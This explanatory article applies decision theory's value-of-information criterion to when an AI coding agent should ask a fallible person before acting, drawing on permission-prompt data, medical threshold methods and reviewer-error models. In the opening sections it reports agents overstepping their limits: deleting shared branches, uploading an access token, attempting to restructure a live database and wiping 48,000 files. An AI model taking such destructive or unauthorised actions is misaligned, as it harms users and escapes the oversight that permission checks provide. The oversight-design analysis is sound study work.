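# When an AI agent should pause to ask a fallible person: the value-of-information criterion

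## The choice before an action: go ahead, drop it or ask

The value-of-information criterion is a rule from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. Under this rule, information is worth gathering only when the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the value of the resources needed to get it. Health economists use the rule to judge whether another clinical study is worth funding. It also applies to the newer problem of when software that can act on its own should stop and ask a person, given that asking takes the person's time and the answer may be wrong.

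An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task by taking steps outside the conversation. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs commands on the user's computer, edits files and fetches web pages, and a single request can set off a long chain of such steps. A pending action is a step that the agent is about to take but could still hold back. The agent can go ahead with it, drop it or ask.

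### The pause in current products

In Claude Code's Manual mode, asking means stopping work and showing a prompt. In Anthropic's example for a routine command, the prompt contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, a notice that it requires approval, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can answer yes, yes with no further prompts for similar commands, yes with a switch to a more automatic mode, or no.

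A product could show this prompt before every step that changes anything, and Claude Code came close to that at first. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default settings required approval for every file write and every command, so a user could not start a large task and walk away. Most of these interruptions only delayed the agent, since users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they are willing to refuse when they have a reason to. People who face a long run of prompts also stop reading them closely, which makes their answers worse.

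The opposite policy is to never ask. Claude Code has a setting that bypasses permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with it on. Cortex Code, a coding agent from the data company Snowflake, has a similar setting, and the company's *Permission modes* warns that the agent can then make destructive changes without asking first.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists mistakes from an internal log: one agent deleted branches (parallel versions of a code project) from a shared server after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to restructure a live database. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (September 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. That is too fast for anyone watching to save much. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent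 deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are folder entries that lead to a different folder elsewhere on the disk. Because of them, a deletion that looks confined to one folder can reach files in another.

Most products now fall between the two policies. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans have run in auto mode, where a second model checks the riskier steps and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually tries another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product returns to manual approval. Anthropic's *permission modes* lists some actions that no mode approves automatically, even when permission checks are bypassed. Dangerous delete commands still bring up a prompt, though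 the user can switch that prompt off.

Such rules sort actions largely by type and by how dangerous they look. The value-of-information criterion instead depends on numbers for the particular case: how likely the action is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, how much an answer would help and how much trouble asking would cause.

### Belief and the default choice

In one case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The request didn't say which, so the agent could at best have estimated how likely it was that the user wanted the deletion. The agent's belief, written *p*, is the probability that the pending action is what the person wants, or is safe.

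The following sections use a simpler deletion as their example. An agent tidying a project is about to delete a batch of files that it believes are unused, with probability *p* = 0.9. Deleting them brings a gain *G* = 10 if they are unused and a loss *L* = 60 if somebody needs them. Dropping the action leaves everything as it was and counts as 0. The numbers are invented, and the units don't matter as long as gains and losses, including the loss from asking a question introduced later, share one scale.

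To compare the options the agent needs the expected value of each, meaning the average result weighted by probability. Poh and Horvitz (1996), in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, give the general form: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products, and choose the action with the highest total. For the deletion this gives

value of acting = *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 9 − 6 = 3.

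Out of a hundred such deletions, ninety would gain 900 in total and ten would lose 600, for a net gain of 300, or 3 per deletion. Dropping the action is worth 0, so an agent that cannot ask should delete the files. Deleting is its default choice, meaning the option with the higher expected value before it gets any answer.

The choice is fairly close, however. Acting and dropping the action have the same expected value when *p* equals *L*/(*G* + *L*), which here is 60/70, or about 0.857. An agent should therefore delete the files if it is 90% sure, but leave them alone if it is only 85% sure. The threshold is high because the loss from a wrong deletion is six times the gain from a right one.

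### What a perfect answer would be worth

Suppose the agent can ask someone who always knows whether the files are needed, and asking subtracts nothing from its gain. Nine times in ten, the person says the files are unused, so the agent deletes them and gains 10. One time in ten, the person says somebody needs them, so the agent drops the action and gains 0. The agent's average gain is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

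Without the answer the agent could expect 3, so the answer is worth 6. This difference is the value of information, which is the expected value of deciding after the answer minus the expected value of deciding now. It doesn't include the query cost *c*, which includes the person's time, the interruption and the delay to the task. Subtracting *c* gives the net value, and under the criterion the agent asks when this is positive.

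The expected gain of 6 comes entirely from avoiding mistakes, since asking has a one in ten chance of saving 60. In the other nine cases, the answer only confirms what the agent was going to do. Information is valuable only if it might change the decision, so a 97% approval rate should worry anyone who designs these prompts.

The same calculation works for any belief. If the default choice is to act, perfect information is worth (1 − *p*)*L*, the expected loss it prevents. If the default choice is to drop the action, perfect information is worth *pG*, the expected gain the agent would otherwise pass up. The figures below use the gain and loss from the running example.

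| Belief *p* | Value of acting now | Default choice | Value with a perfect answer | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −25 | drop | 5 | 5 |
| 0.80 | −4 | drop | 8 | 8 |
| 0.857 | 0 | either | 8.57 | 8.57 |
| 0.90 | 3 | act | 9 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 9.3 | act | 9.9 | 0.6 |

A perfect answer is worth most to the agent at *p* = 0.857, where acting and dropping the action are tied, rather than at *p* = 0.5, where the agent is most unsure. At 0.5 the decision is easy because deleting is a very bad bet, and the answer is worth less than it is at 0.9. A rule such as "ask whenever confidence is below 90%" does not reflect this because it leaves out what is at stake on either side.

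In any decision, the value of perfect information is never negative. Poh and Horvitz prove this by showing that choosing the best action separately for each state of the world cannot do worse on average than choosing one action for all of them. *Value of Information* (2017), a paper on planning medical research, describes the value of perfect information as an upper bound on the expected gain from any new information. The bound holds because, as Poh and Horvitz also prove, learning a fact that bears on the outcome only through a second fact can never be worth more than learning the second. A person's yes or no bears on the outcome of the deletion only as evidence about whether anyone needs the files, so it cannot be worth more than knowing for certain whether anyone does.

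In the running example, then, no answer from anyone can be worth more than 6. If asking would reduce the payoff by 7, the agent should not ask, even if it knows nothing about the person. A question that would reduce the payoff by 2 is within the limit, but may still not be worth asking if the person's answers are poor.

The ceiling holds only if the person can do no more than inform the choice between deleting and not deleting. Someone who replies "move them to an archive instead" adds a third option, which might be better than both. Simple subtraction also requires a decision-maker who is neutral towards risk, or at least one who values a gamble at exactly that much more when the same amount is added to every outcome. Poh and Horvitz show that in other cases, finding what the information is worth means solving an equation. The running example keeps to the simple case.

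### From business decisions to software

*One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the formal study of the value of information back at least to the statistician David Blackwell, who compared experiments by how much they reduce expected loss. The usual citation for the expected value of perfect information is *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, which Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School published in 1961.

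Schlaifer had trained as a classical Greek scholar and took over the school's statistics teaching when its only statistician retired. According to Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, Schlaifer read the standard works without coaching, decided they were wrong, and began to teach a version that tied uncertainty directly to the decisions managers had to make. Raiffa remembered the 1961 book as having a very limited circulation at first. Fienberg, who had sat in on Schlaifer and Raiffa's seminar as a student, credited the book in *The Early Statistical Years* (2008) with a tremendous impact on the revival of Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence arrives.

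Raiffa drew the problem as a tree with four moves for students with little mathematics. The decision-maker chooses an experiment, sees its result, chooses an act, and finally learns the truth. Similarly, the agent chooses whether to ask, hears the answer if it asked, deletes the files or keeps them, and finds out whether anybody needed them. Raiffa and Schlaifer also collected probabilities from working engineers and marketing specialists, and found that these experts were too sure of themselves. Ranges that should have contained the true figure half the time contained it about a third of the time. An agent's *p* is also a judgement, and could be off in the same way.

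In 1966, Ronald Howard of Stanford defined the value of perfect information as the most that a decision-maker would pay for it, as Poh and Horvitz report. The medical literature that grew out of this work distinguishes perfect information from what a real study can provide. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, call the value of a real study's information the expected value of sample information, and consider a study worth funding if that value exceeds the cost of collecting the data. A study of a few hundred patients changes the odds but doesn't settle the question. A person's answer to an agent is the same kind of evidence, and a noisy answer is one that is right more often than not but sometimes wrong.

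Software that chooses between acting and asking came in 1999, when Horvitz described a program called LookOut in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. LookOut ran alongside Microsoft's email and calendar software. When the user opened a message, a classifier trained on about 1,000 examples estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment.

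Horvitz chose among acting, doing nothing and asking by expected utility. Each option has one value if the user wants the service and another if not, so its expected value is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service. The best option at any probability is the one whose line is highest. Asking is typically worse than acting when the user wants the service, because it wastes a moment, and better than acting when the user does not. This produces two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two and acts above the upper one. LookOut's users could set the thresholds themselves.

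Horvitz's scheme also applies to the file deletion. Suppose for now that the person never errs and that asking lowers the payoff by 1. Asking is then worth 9 if the files are unused and −1 if somebody needs them. It is better than dropping the deletion when *p* is above *c*/*G*, which is 0.1, and better than going ahead until *p* reaches 1 − *c*/*L*, about 0.983. When asking lowers the payoff this little and the person is infallible, an agent should almost always ask unless it is nearly certain.

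People make mistakes, but Horvitz's formulas have no separate term for a user who gives the wrong answer. The running example uses two numbers to describe the person's reliability, because she can be wrong in two ways. Her pass rate, *a* = 0.95, is the probability that she approves a good deletion, so she blocks 5% of good deletions. Her catch rate, *d* = 0.7, is the probability that she rejects a bad deletion, so she approves 30% of bad ones.

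## What one imperfect answer is worth

The agent has to put a value on the person's answer before hearing it. Since it knows how often she errs in each direction, it can work out how likely she is to say yes or no, what it would do in each case, and how well that would turn out on average. This calculation is myopic, meaning it assumes the agent asks at most one question and then decides. It also takes her pass rate of 0.95 and catch rate of 0.7 as known, though in practice somebody has to estimate them.

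### How an answer changes the belief

Imagine a thousand deletions like the one in the example. With *p* = 0.9, nobody needs the files in 900 cases and somebody does in the other 100. If the agent asks every time, the answers come out like this:

| | She approves | She rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files unused | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Files needed | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 885 | 115 | 1,000 |

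Of the 885 deletions she approves, 855 are good, so after a yes the agent's belief should rise from 0.9 to 855/885, or about 0.966. After a no it should fall to 45/115, or about 0.391. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, does the same sum in symbols:

belief after approval = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

belief after rejection = *p*(1 − *a*) / (*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*d*)

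Her no is stronger evidence than her yes. A yes multiplies the odds that the files are unused by *a*/(1 − *d*), which is about 3.2, while a no divides them by *d*/(1 − *a*), which is 14. The difference arises because she rarely objects to a good deletion but approves three in ten bad ones. Even after a no, the files are unused nearly four times in ten.

### From the new belief to a value

The agent now chooses the better option under each answer. Deleting the files is better than dropping the action when the agent's belief is above 0.857. After a yes, the agent therefore deletes them, which is worth 0.966 × 10 − 0.034 × 60, or about 7.63. After a no, deleting would be worth about −32.6, so the agent drops the action and gets 0. She says yes 88.5% of the time, so the average value is 0.885 × 7.63 + 0.115 × 0 = 6.75.

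Deciding with her answer is worth 6.75 and deciding without it is worth 3, so her answer is worth 3.75. If the query cost is 1, the net value is 2.75 and the agent should ask. A perfect answer would have been worth 6, which is 2.25 more than hers. Of that difference, 1.8 comes from bad deletions she approves and 0.45 from good ones she blocks.

There is a quicker way to the same number. An agent whose default choice is to act changes course only when she says no. If the no is correct, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)*d*, it prevents a loss of *L*. If the no is mistaken, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *a*), the agent gives up a gain of *G*. So when the default choice is to act,

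value of information = (1 − *p*)*dL* − *p*(1 − *a*)*G* = 4.2 − 0.45 = 3.75.

When the default choice is to drop the action, only a yes makes a difference. A correct yes brings in a gain the agent would have missed, and a mistaken yes brings on a loss it would have avoided:

value of information = *paG* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*.

If either expression is negative, the value of information is 0. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the files are unused. The formula for acting gives 0.42 − 0.495 = −0.075, so the agent would lose 0.075 on average by following her answer. But a no lowers its belief only to 0.876, which is still above 0.857, so it would delete the files even if she objected, and her answer has no value.

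Both formulas also assume that a yes makes the deletion more likely to be good, which is true only if *a* + *d* is greater than 1. Someone who approves 97% of prompts without looking has a pass rate of 0.97 and a catch rate of 0.03, which add up to 1. Her answers don't depend on the files, so their value is 0 whatever the agent believes. If the sum were below 1, the agent would do better to treat her yes as a no.

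### The band of beliefs in which asking pays

With *G*, *L* and the person's two rates fixed, the value of her answer depends only on how sure the agent already is.

| Belief *p* | Default choice | Belief after a yes | Belief after a no | Value of information | Net value at *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | drop | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.70 | drop | 0.88 | 0.14 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | drop | 0.93 | 0.22 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
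| 0.857 | either | 0.95 | 0.30 | 5.57 | 4.57 |
| 0.90 | act | 0.97 | 0.39 | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| 0.96 | act | 0.99 | 0.63 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.98 | act | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.35 | −0.65 |
| 0.99 | act | 0.997 | 0.88 | 0 | −1 |

Asking has positive net value only in a band of beliefs around the point where acting and dropping the action are equally good. Setting the formula for a default of dropping equal to *c* and solving for *p* gives the lower end of the band. Doing the same with the formula for a default of acting gives the upper end.

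lower end = ((1 − *d*)*L* + *c*) / (*aG* + (1 − *d*)*L*) = 19/27.5 ≈ 0.69

upper end = (*dL* − *c*) / (*dL* + (1 − *a*)*G*) = 41/42.5 ≈ 0.965

Below 0.69 the agent should drop the deletion without asking, above 0.965 it should go ahead without asking, and in between it should ask.

Doctors have used this band for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, considers a physician who can withhold a treatment, give it, or first order a test that is itself risky and sometimes wrong. It derives a lower probability of disease, below which the physician should withhold treatment, and a higher one, above which the physician should treat without testing. The test is worth doing only between the two. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, derives the two formulas above for medical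 students, using different letters. In the medical version, *G* is the harm of leaving a sick patient untreated, *L* is the harm of treating a healthy one, and *c* is the cost of the test. The pass rate corresponds to the test's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and the catch rate to its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears).

For an infallible person and the same query cost, Horvitz's scheme gave a band from 0.1 to 0.983. The person's mistakes barely move the upper end, but they raise the lower end to 0.69. Near the upper end, the agent would delete without asking, so only a no changes its decision, and a mistaken no costs only 10. Near the lower end, only a yes changes its decision, and she says yes to 30% of bad deletions, each of which costs 60. The agent therefore has good reason to call off a planned deletion when she says no, but little reason to make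 one it thought was probably wrong just because she says yes.

The band narrows as *c* increases. It runs from about 0.76 to 0.92 at *c* = 3 and shrinks to the single point 0.857 at *c* = 5.57. This person's answer is worth most at that point, where its value is *GL*/(*G* + *L*) multiplied by (*a* + *d* − 1). The first factor is 8.57, the value of a perfect answer there, and the second is 0.65, so at its best her answer has 65% of the value of a perfect one. Even at *c* = 0, the band covers only beliefs from about 0.65 to 0.988, and outside those limits her answer is worth exactly 0.

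### Why a free answer cannot hurt on average

The value of a free answer never drops below 0, even though the person makes mistakes, because the agent can still ignore what she says. Without asking, the agent has two plans. It can delete regardless, which is worth 3 in the running example, or drop the deletion regardless, which is worth 0. Asking adds two more plans. The agent can delete only if she says yes, which is worth 6.75, or do the opposite of what she says, which is worth −3.75. Since asking for free removes neither of the original plans, the best of the four can't be worse than the best of those two.

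The general version of this argument is usually named after the British statistician I. J. Good, who published a three-page proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on everything they know to one based only on who the jockey is. On the theory of probability Ayer was attacking, each is correct relative to its own evidence, so it is hard to say why the better-informed one is better. Good answered that acting on the better-informed probability has an expected payoff at least as high as acting on the other.

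His proof has the same form as the one Poh and Horvitz give for perfect information, except that the agent chooses an act for each possible result of an observation and not for each state of the world. For each act *j* and each result *k*, let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the payoff from doing *j* in the cases where *k* turns up, weighted by how probable those cases are. The best total from choosing an act after each result, on the left, is at least as large as the best total from a single act, on the right:

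Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*)

Deleting has a weighted payoff of 6.75 in the cases where she says yes and −3.75 in the cases where she says no. Dropping the action gives 0 in both. The left side is 6.75 + 0 = 6.75, and the right side is the larger of 6.75 − 3.75 = 3 and 0, which is 3. The two sides are equal only when one act is best whatever the result.

Field and Bonsall (2018) give a shorter proof in *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*. It uses the fact that an agent's possible beliefs after an observation, weighted by their probabilities, must average to its belief before. In the example, 0.885 × 0.966 + 0.115 × 0.391 is about 0.9. The agent can't expect to become more confident by asking, so deleting whatever the answer is worth 3 on average, the same as deleting without asking. Asking can improve the expected result only if the agent acts differently after different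 answers.

Good was not the first to prove it. Torsell recounts that Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a two-page note, which stayed unpublished until the philosopher Brian Skyrms found it in the Cambridge archives in 1986. Leonard Savage included a proof in his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics. Torsell suggests that the first proof came from the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who showed in 1931 that a person making a series of bets can expect to gain at least as much in total with more information as with less.

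The theorem holds only on average. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow give the example of a free tip on a horse race, which may well be wrong but is still worth hearing. The tipster doesn't have to be reliable, so long as the listener has some opinion of how reliable he is. Similarly, the person blocks 45 harmless deletions out of the thousand, and in those cases the agent would have done better not to ask her.

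### What the theorem assumes

Good's theorem assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly, which it cannot do if it is wrong about the person's reliability. Suppose the agent's belief is 0.7 and it would not delete by default. It thinks the person's catch rate is 0.7, so it expects to gain 1.25 by asking and deleting if she says yes. If she actually catches only 40% of bad deletions, the true average is 6.65 − 10.8 = −4.15, so the agent would have done better not to ask, even though the question was free. The theorem still holds under the agent's own probabilities, but it does not guarantee a gain when those probabilities are wrong.

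The observation must also be free, in time and lost opportunities as well as money. Wheeler describes the common view among Bayesians that supposed exceptions to Good's principle involve a hidden cost of learning. Once that cost is made explicit, the problem is an ordinary trade-off. Field and Bonsall, who study animals, subtract a cost *c* from the payoff of every action that follows an observation. If no observation would change what the animal does, gathering the information has a value of −*c*. They suggest that this may partly explain why sleeping animals are slow to notice what is going on around them. An agent that asks about a deletion when its belief is 0.99 is in the same position, with a net value of −1 in the table above.

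The agent also has to keep the final choice, because the value of asking stays at 0 or above only if the agent can ignore an answer that isn't good enough. An agent that must obey the answer can lose by asking. For example, at a belief of 0.5, deleting whenever she says yes has an expected value of −4.25.

Asking must also not change the facts that the outcome depends on. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a case in which it is better not to look. A predictor has put money in one of two boxes, depending on whether she expected the player to look out of a window before choosing. If she expected him not to look, she put $2 in the white box. If she expected him to look, she put $1 in the black box. A player who thinks both equally likely, and doesn't look, takes the white box and expects $1. Looking would convince him that she had expected it, so he would take the black box, which by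 his present estimate is worth only 50 cents. People can likewise adapt to an agent's permission prompts. If users know that an agent always asks before deleting anything, they may give it vaguer instructions, and its habit of asking would then make its mistakes more common.

Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample is stranger. A clock face has no markings, and its single hand can point in any of 60 directions. An observer who looks can tell the hand's position only to within one place on either side. Before looking, the observer may buy a bet that the position is an odd number or a bet that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins, so neither is worth buying when odd and even are equally likely. Suppose the hand is at 53. A glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities, two of which are even, so the observer buys the bet on even and loses. Looking leads to a losing bet at every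 position, and the observer knows this in advance, so it is better not to look. The example depends on the idea that people can receive evidence without being able to tell exactly what evidence they have received. Ahmed and Salow accept that this idea is open to dispute, and argue only that a supposed platitude shouldn't depend on it. A click on "yes" or "no" avoids the problem, because the agent knows which one it got. A typed reply such as "those look old to me" is more like the clock, since the agent may be unsure whether it has been given permission.

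One source of information, the agent's existing records, comes close to meeting all these conditions. Good treated consulting one's own records as an observation like any other, worth making whenever it takes negligible time and effort. An agent that is unsure which branches or files a user meant therefore has a reason to reread the request and check the project's history before it interrupts anyone.

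### Comparing two fallible people

An agent that could ask either of two people would want to know whose answer is worth more. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, worked out when the ranking of two sources doesn't depend on the decision. He called one source more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a decision-maker can use it to achieve any pattern of expected losses achievable with the other.

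He also related this to a more concrete test of whether adding random errors to the better source's answers would reproduce the poorer source's answers. Suppose the person in the example gets distracted and clicks "yes" without reading on one prompt in five. Her pass rate rises from 0.95 to 0.96 because some good deletions she would have blocked now get through, but her catch rate falls from 0.7 to 0.56. Her distracted answers are her careful answers with noise added, so they can't be worth more to anyone in any decision, even though her pass rate is higher.

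When there are only two possible states of the world, such as files being needed or not, one source is at least as useful as another in every decision exactly when adding noise to its answers can reproduce the other's. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, notes that the sources can then be compared by their rates of two kinds of error, which here are false rejections and false approvals. A person with lower rates of both is the better source for every decision. If one person has a lower rate of false rejections and the other a lower rate of false approvals, it may be impossible to rank them.

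The 1951 paper gives an exact test for comparing sources that answer only yes or no. One source is more informative than another only if, from a starting belief of 0.5, its yes raises the belief at least as much and its no lowers it at least as much. The table applies this test to the person in the example, to the same person when distracted, and to a stricter colleague who catches 90% of bad deletions but also blocks 20% of good ones. The last two columns give the value of each person's answer at *p* = 0.9 and *G* = 10.

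| Person | Pass rate | Catch rate | From 0.5, after a yes | From 0.5, after a no | Value at *L* = 60 | Value at *L* = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 3.75 | 4.95 |
| Distracted | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 3.00 | 3.36 |
| Strict colleague | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 3.60 | 6.00 |

The original person's yes and no are each at least as reliable as when she is distracted, and her answer is worth more at both levels of loss. She and the strict colleague can't be ranked in general, because her no is stronger evidence than his, while his yes is stronger evidence than hers. When a wrong deletion costs 60, the agent should prefer to ask her, because the colleague blocks too many harmless deletions. Her answer is worth 3.75 and his is worth 3.6. When a wrong deletion costs 120, acting without asking is worth 9 − 12 = −3, so the default changes to dropping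 the action. The agent then needs a yes it can trust, which makes the colleague's answer worth more, at 6.0 compared with 4.95 for hers. Their answers are worth the same at a loss of 67.5.

A company therefore can't pick its best reviewer from accuracy figures alone unless one reviewer is at least as good as all the others in Blackwell's sense. Blackwell's own example shows both situations. A statistician knows how common two characteristics are in a population and wants to know whether they occur together more or less often than by chance. Each observation can come from one of four groups, made up of the people who have or lack each characteristic. Sampling from the rarest group is best whatever the decision, but two of the other three usually can't be ranked against each other.

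### Why removing uncertainty can be worth nothing

A different approach is to ask the question expected to remove the most uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. For a yes-or-no matter with probability *p*, entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). It equals 1 bit when *p* is 0.5, as for a coin toss, and falls to 0 as *p* approaches 0 or 1. A question's information gain is how much its answer is expected to reduce entropy. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a measure of this kind for choosing between experiments, but he meant it for experiments that aim to gain knowledge about the world, not to reach decisions.

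When an agent is deciding whether to delete files, the two measures can disagree badly. At a belief of 0.5, the person's answer removes about 0.37 bits on average, more than a third of the agent's uncertainty. At 0.9 it removes only about 0.17 bits. Yet the answer is worth nothing at 0.5 and 3.75 at 0.9. Starting from 0.5, a no lowers the belief to 0.07 and a yes raises it to 0.76. Both are below the 0.857 threshold for deleting, so the agent leaves the files alone whatever she says. An agent that asked whenever it was most uncertain would ask many questions whose answers make no difference to what it does.

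Information gain also doesn't depend on the stakes. If every gain and loss in the example were ten times as large, the answer would be worth 37.5 instead of 3.75, but it would still remove 0.17 bits. An agent that relies on information gain can therefore ask the wrong person. At a belief of 0.9, the original person's answer removes about 0.17 bits and the strict colleague's about 0.14, so the agent would ask the original person whatever the stakes. When a wrong deletion loses 120, asking the original person instead of the colleague lowers expected value by 1.05 each time.

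Less uncertainty does sometimes mean a better decision. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that one source is at least as informative as another in Blackwell's sense exactly when it reduces expected uncertainty by at least as much on every concave measure of uncertainty. Entropy is only one such measure, so a larger reduction in entropy is not enough. Field and Bonsall mention a result from biology in which information gain sets an upper limit on the value of information, but it applies only when the payoff is the long-term growth rate of a lineage. That limit does not apply to an agent weighing a gain of 10 against a loss of 60.

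Some questions remove uncertainty about things that don't matter to the decision. Poh and Horvitz prove that even perfect information about a fact is worth 0 if the fact has no bearing on how good the outcome will be, whichever action is chosen. Suppose each of eight colleagues is equally likely to have created the files, and the agent has no reason to think that the creator's identity affects whether anyone still needs them. Finding out who created them would remove 3 bits of uncertainty, more than any answer about the files themselves could, but it wouldn't help the agent decide whether to delete them.

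## How often the person is right, and about what

In the running example, the person's answer is worth 3.75 because her pass rate is 0.95 and her catch rate is 0.7. A real agent has to estimate both rates and determine whether they apply to the action it is considering, since someone who notices most bad file deletions may not know what an unfamiliar command does.

### Two fixed rates

The simplest model of a fallible person gives her one pass rate and one catch rate for every action. What a product can easily record is something else, namely how often she says yes. That figure mixes the two rates with the quality of the agent's proposals:

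approval rate = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

The person in the example approves 88.5% of deletions, and so does someone who clicks "yes" at random 88.5% of the time. Out of a thousand deletions, each approves about 885, but she approves 30 bad ones and the random clicker approves about 88, so her answers are worth 3.75 and the random clicker's are worth nothing. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts is just as ambiguous, since a flawless reviewer would produce it if 3% of the actions were bad. To tell a careful reviewer from a careless one, you need to know which actions were bad.

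In an experiment, the researcher writes the actions and so knows which ones the person should allow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who decided on each action separately allowed 94.1% of the required actions and blocked 59.6% of the others. If we use those figures as the pass and catch rates in the running example, an answer would be worth about 3.

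The catch rate averaged 59.6% but varied widely by action. Participants blocked a public post about the user's travels 79% of the time, but a phone call to the airport only 12% of the time. They blocked the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, the action closest to the running example, 65% of the time. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, and a participant who let the assistant phone the airport may have liked the idea. The catch rate for the other six actions is 68%. So an agent needs a separate catch rate for each kind of action, and someone has to decide which actions count as bad.

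The same experiment suggests that a person's catch rate depends partly on the setting. Another 35 participants first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreach actions they were prompted about. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3%, although the descriptions of the actions were identical. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because participants who had chosen "never" for an action weren't prompted about it. But the rule-writers also blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach in total (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1).

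### Errors that shrink as the stakes rise

A fixed catch rate treats a $12 insurance policy and a deleted database alike, and one would hope that people look harder at the database. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a study of when a robot should let a person switch it off, use a model with this property. They call the person noisily rational. She approves an action of value *U* with probability

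1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/*b*))

where *b* measures how noisy her judgement is. If the action is worth 0, she is equally likely to say yes or no. The further its value lies from 0 in either direction, the more likely she is to get it right. At *b* = 0 she never errs, and as *b* grows without limit her answers become coin tosses.

In the running example, a good deletion has *U* = 10 and a bad one has *U* = −60. At *b* = 20, she approves the good one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), so her pass rate is 0.62. She approves the bad one with probability 1/(1 + exp(3)), or 0.05, so her catch rate is 0.95. On average, her correct rejections save 0.1 × 0.953 × 60 = 5.7 and her mistaken ones lose 0.9 × 0.378 × 10 = 3.4, so her answer is worth 2.3.

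| Noise *b* | Approves a good deletion | Approves a bad deletion | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 6 |
| 5 | 88% | under 0.001% | 4.9 |
| 20 | 62% | 5% | 2.3 |
| 50 | 55% | 23% | 0.6 |
| 100 | 52% | 35% | 0 |

At *b* = 20, nearly all of the noisily rational person's shortfall from a perfect answer comes from blocking good deletions, because she takes little care over them when only 10 is at stake. For the person with fixed rates, most of the shortfall comes from approving bad deletions. Once *b* passes about 72, the noisily rational person blocks so many good deletions that the agent does better to ignore her.

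The formula is also symmetrical, so she rejects an action worth −10 exactly as often as she approves one worth 10. If a wrong action does at least as much harm as a right one does good, her catch rate must be at least as high as her pass rate, whatever the value of *b*. Yan's participants had a pass rate of 94% and a catch rate of 60%. That alone doesn't refute the model, because an unwanted lounge pass is a small harm, perhaps smaller than the benefit of a ride to the airport.

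Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present the model as a very simple account of error that covers occasional wrong decisions in unimportant situations. Their example of a person whom a machine should not defer to is different. A self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The high stakes don't reduce the toddler's errors, because the toddler can't tell whether anything is wrong with the driving. The model can represent this only with a very large *b*, which makes the child's choices close to random whatever the stakes.

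### Reviewers who cannot see the consequence

People asked to approve an agent's action can lack the information they need to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and people's files, and found that the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

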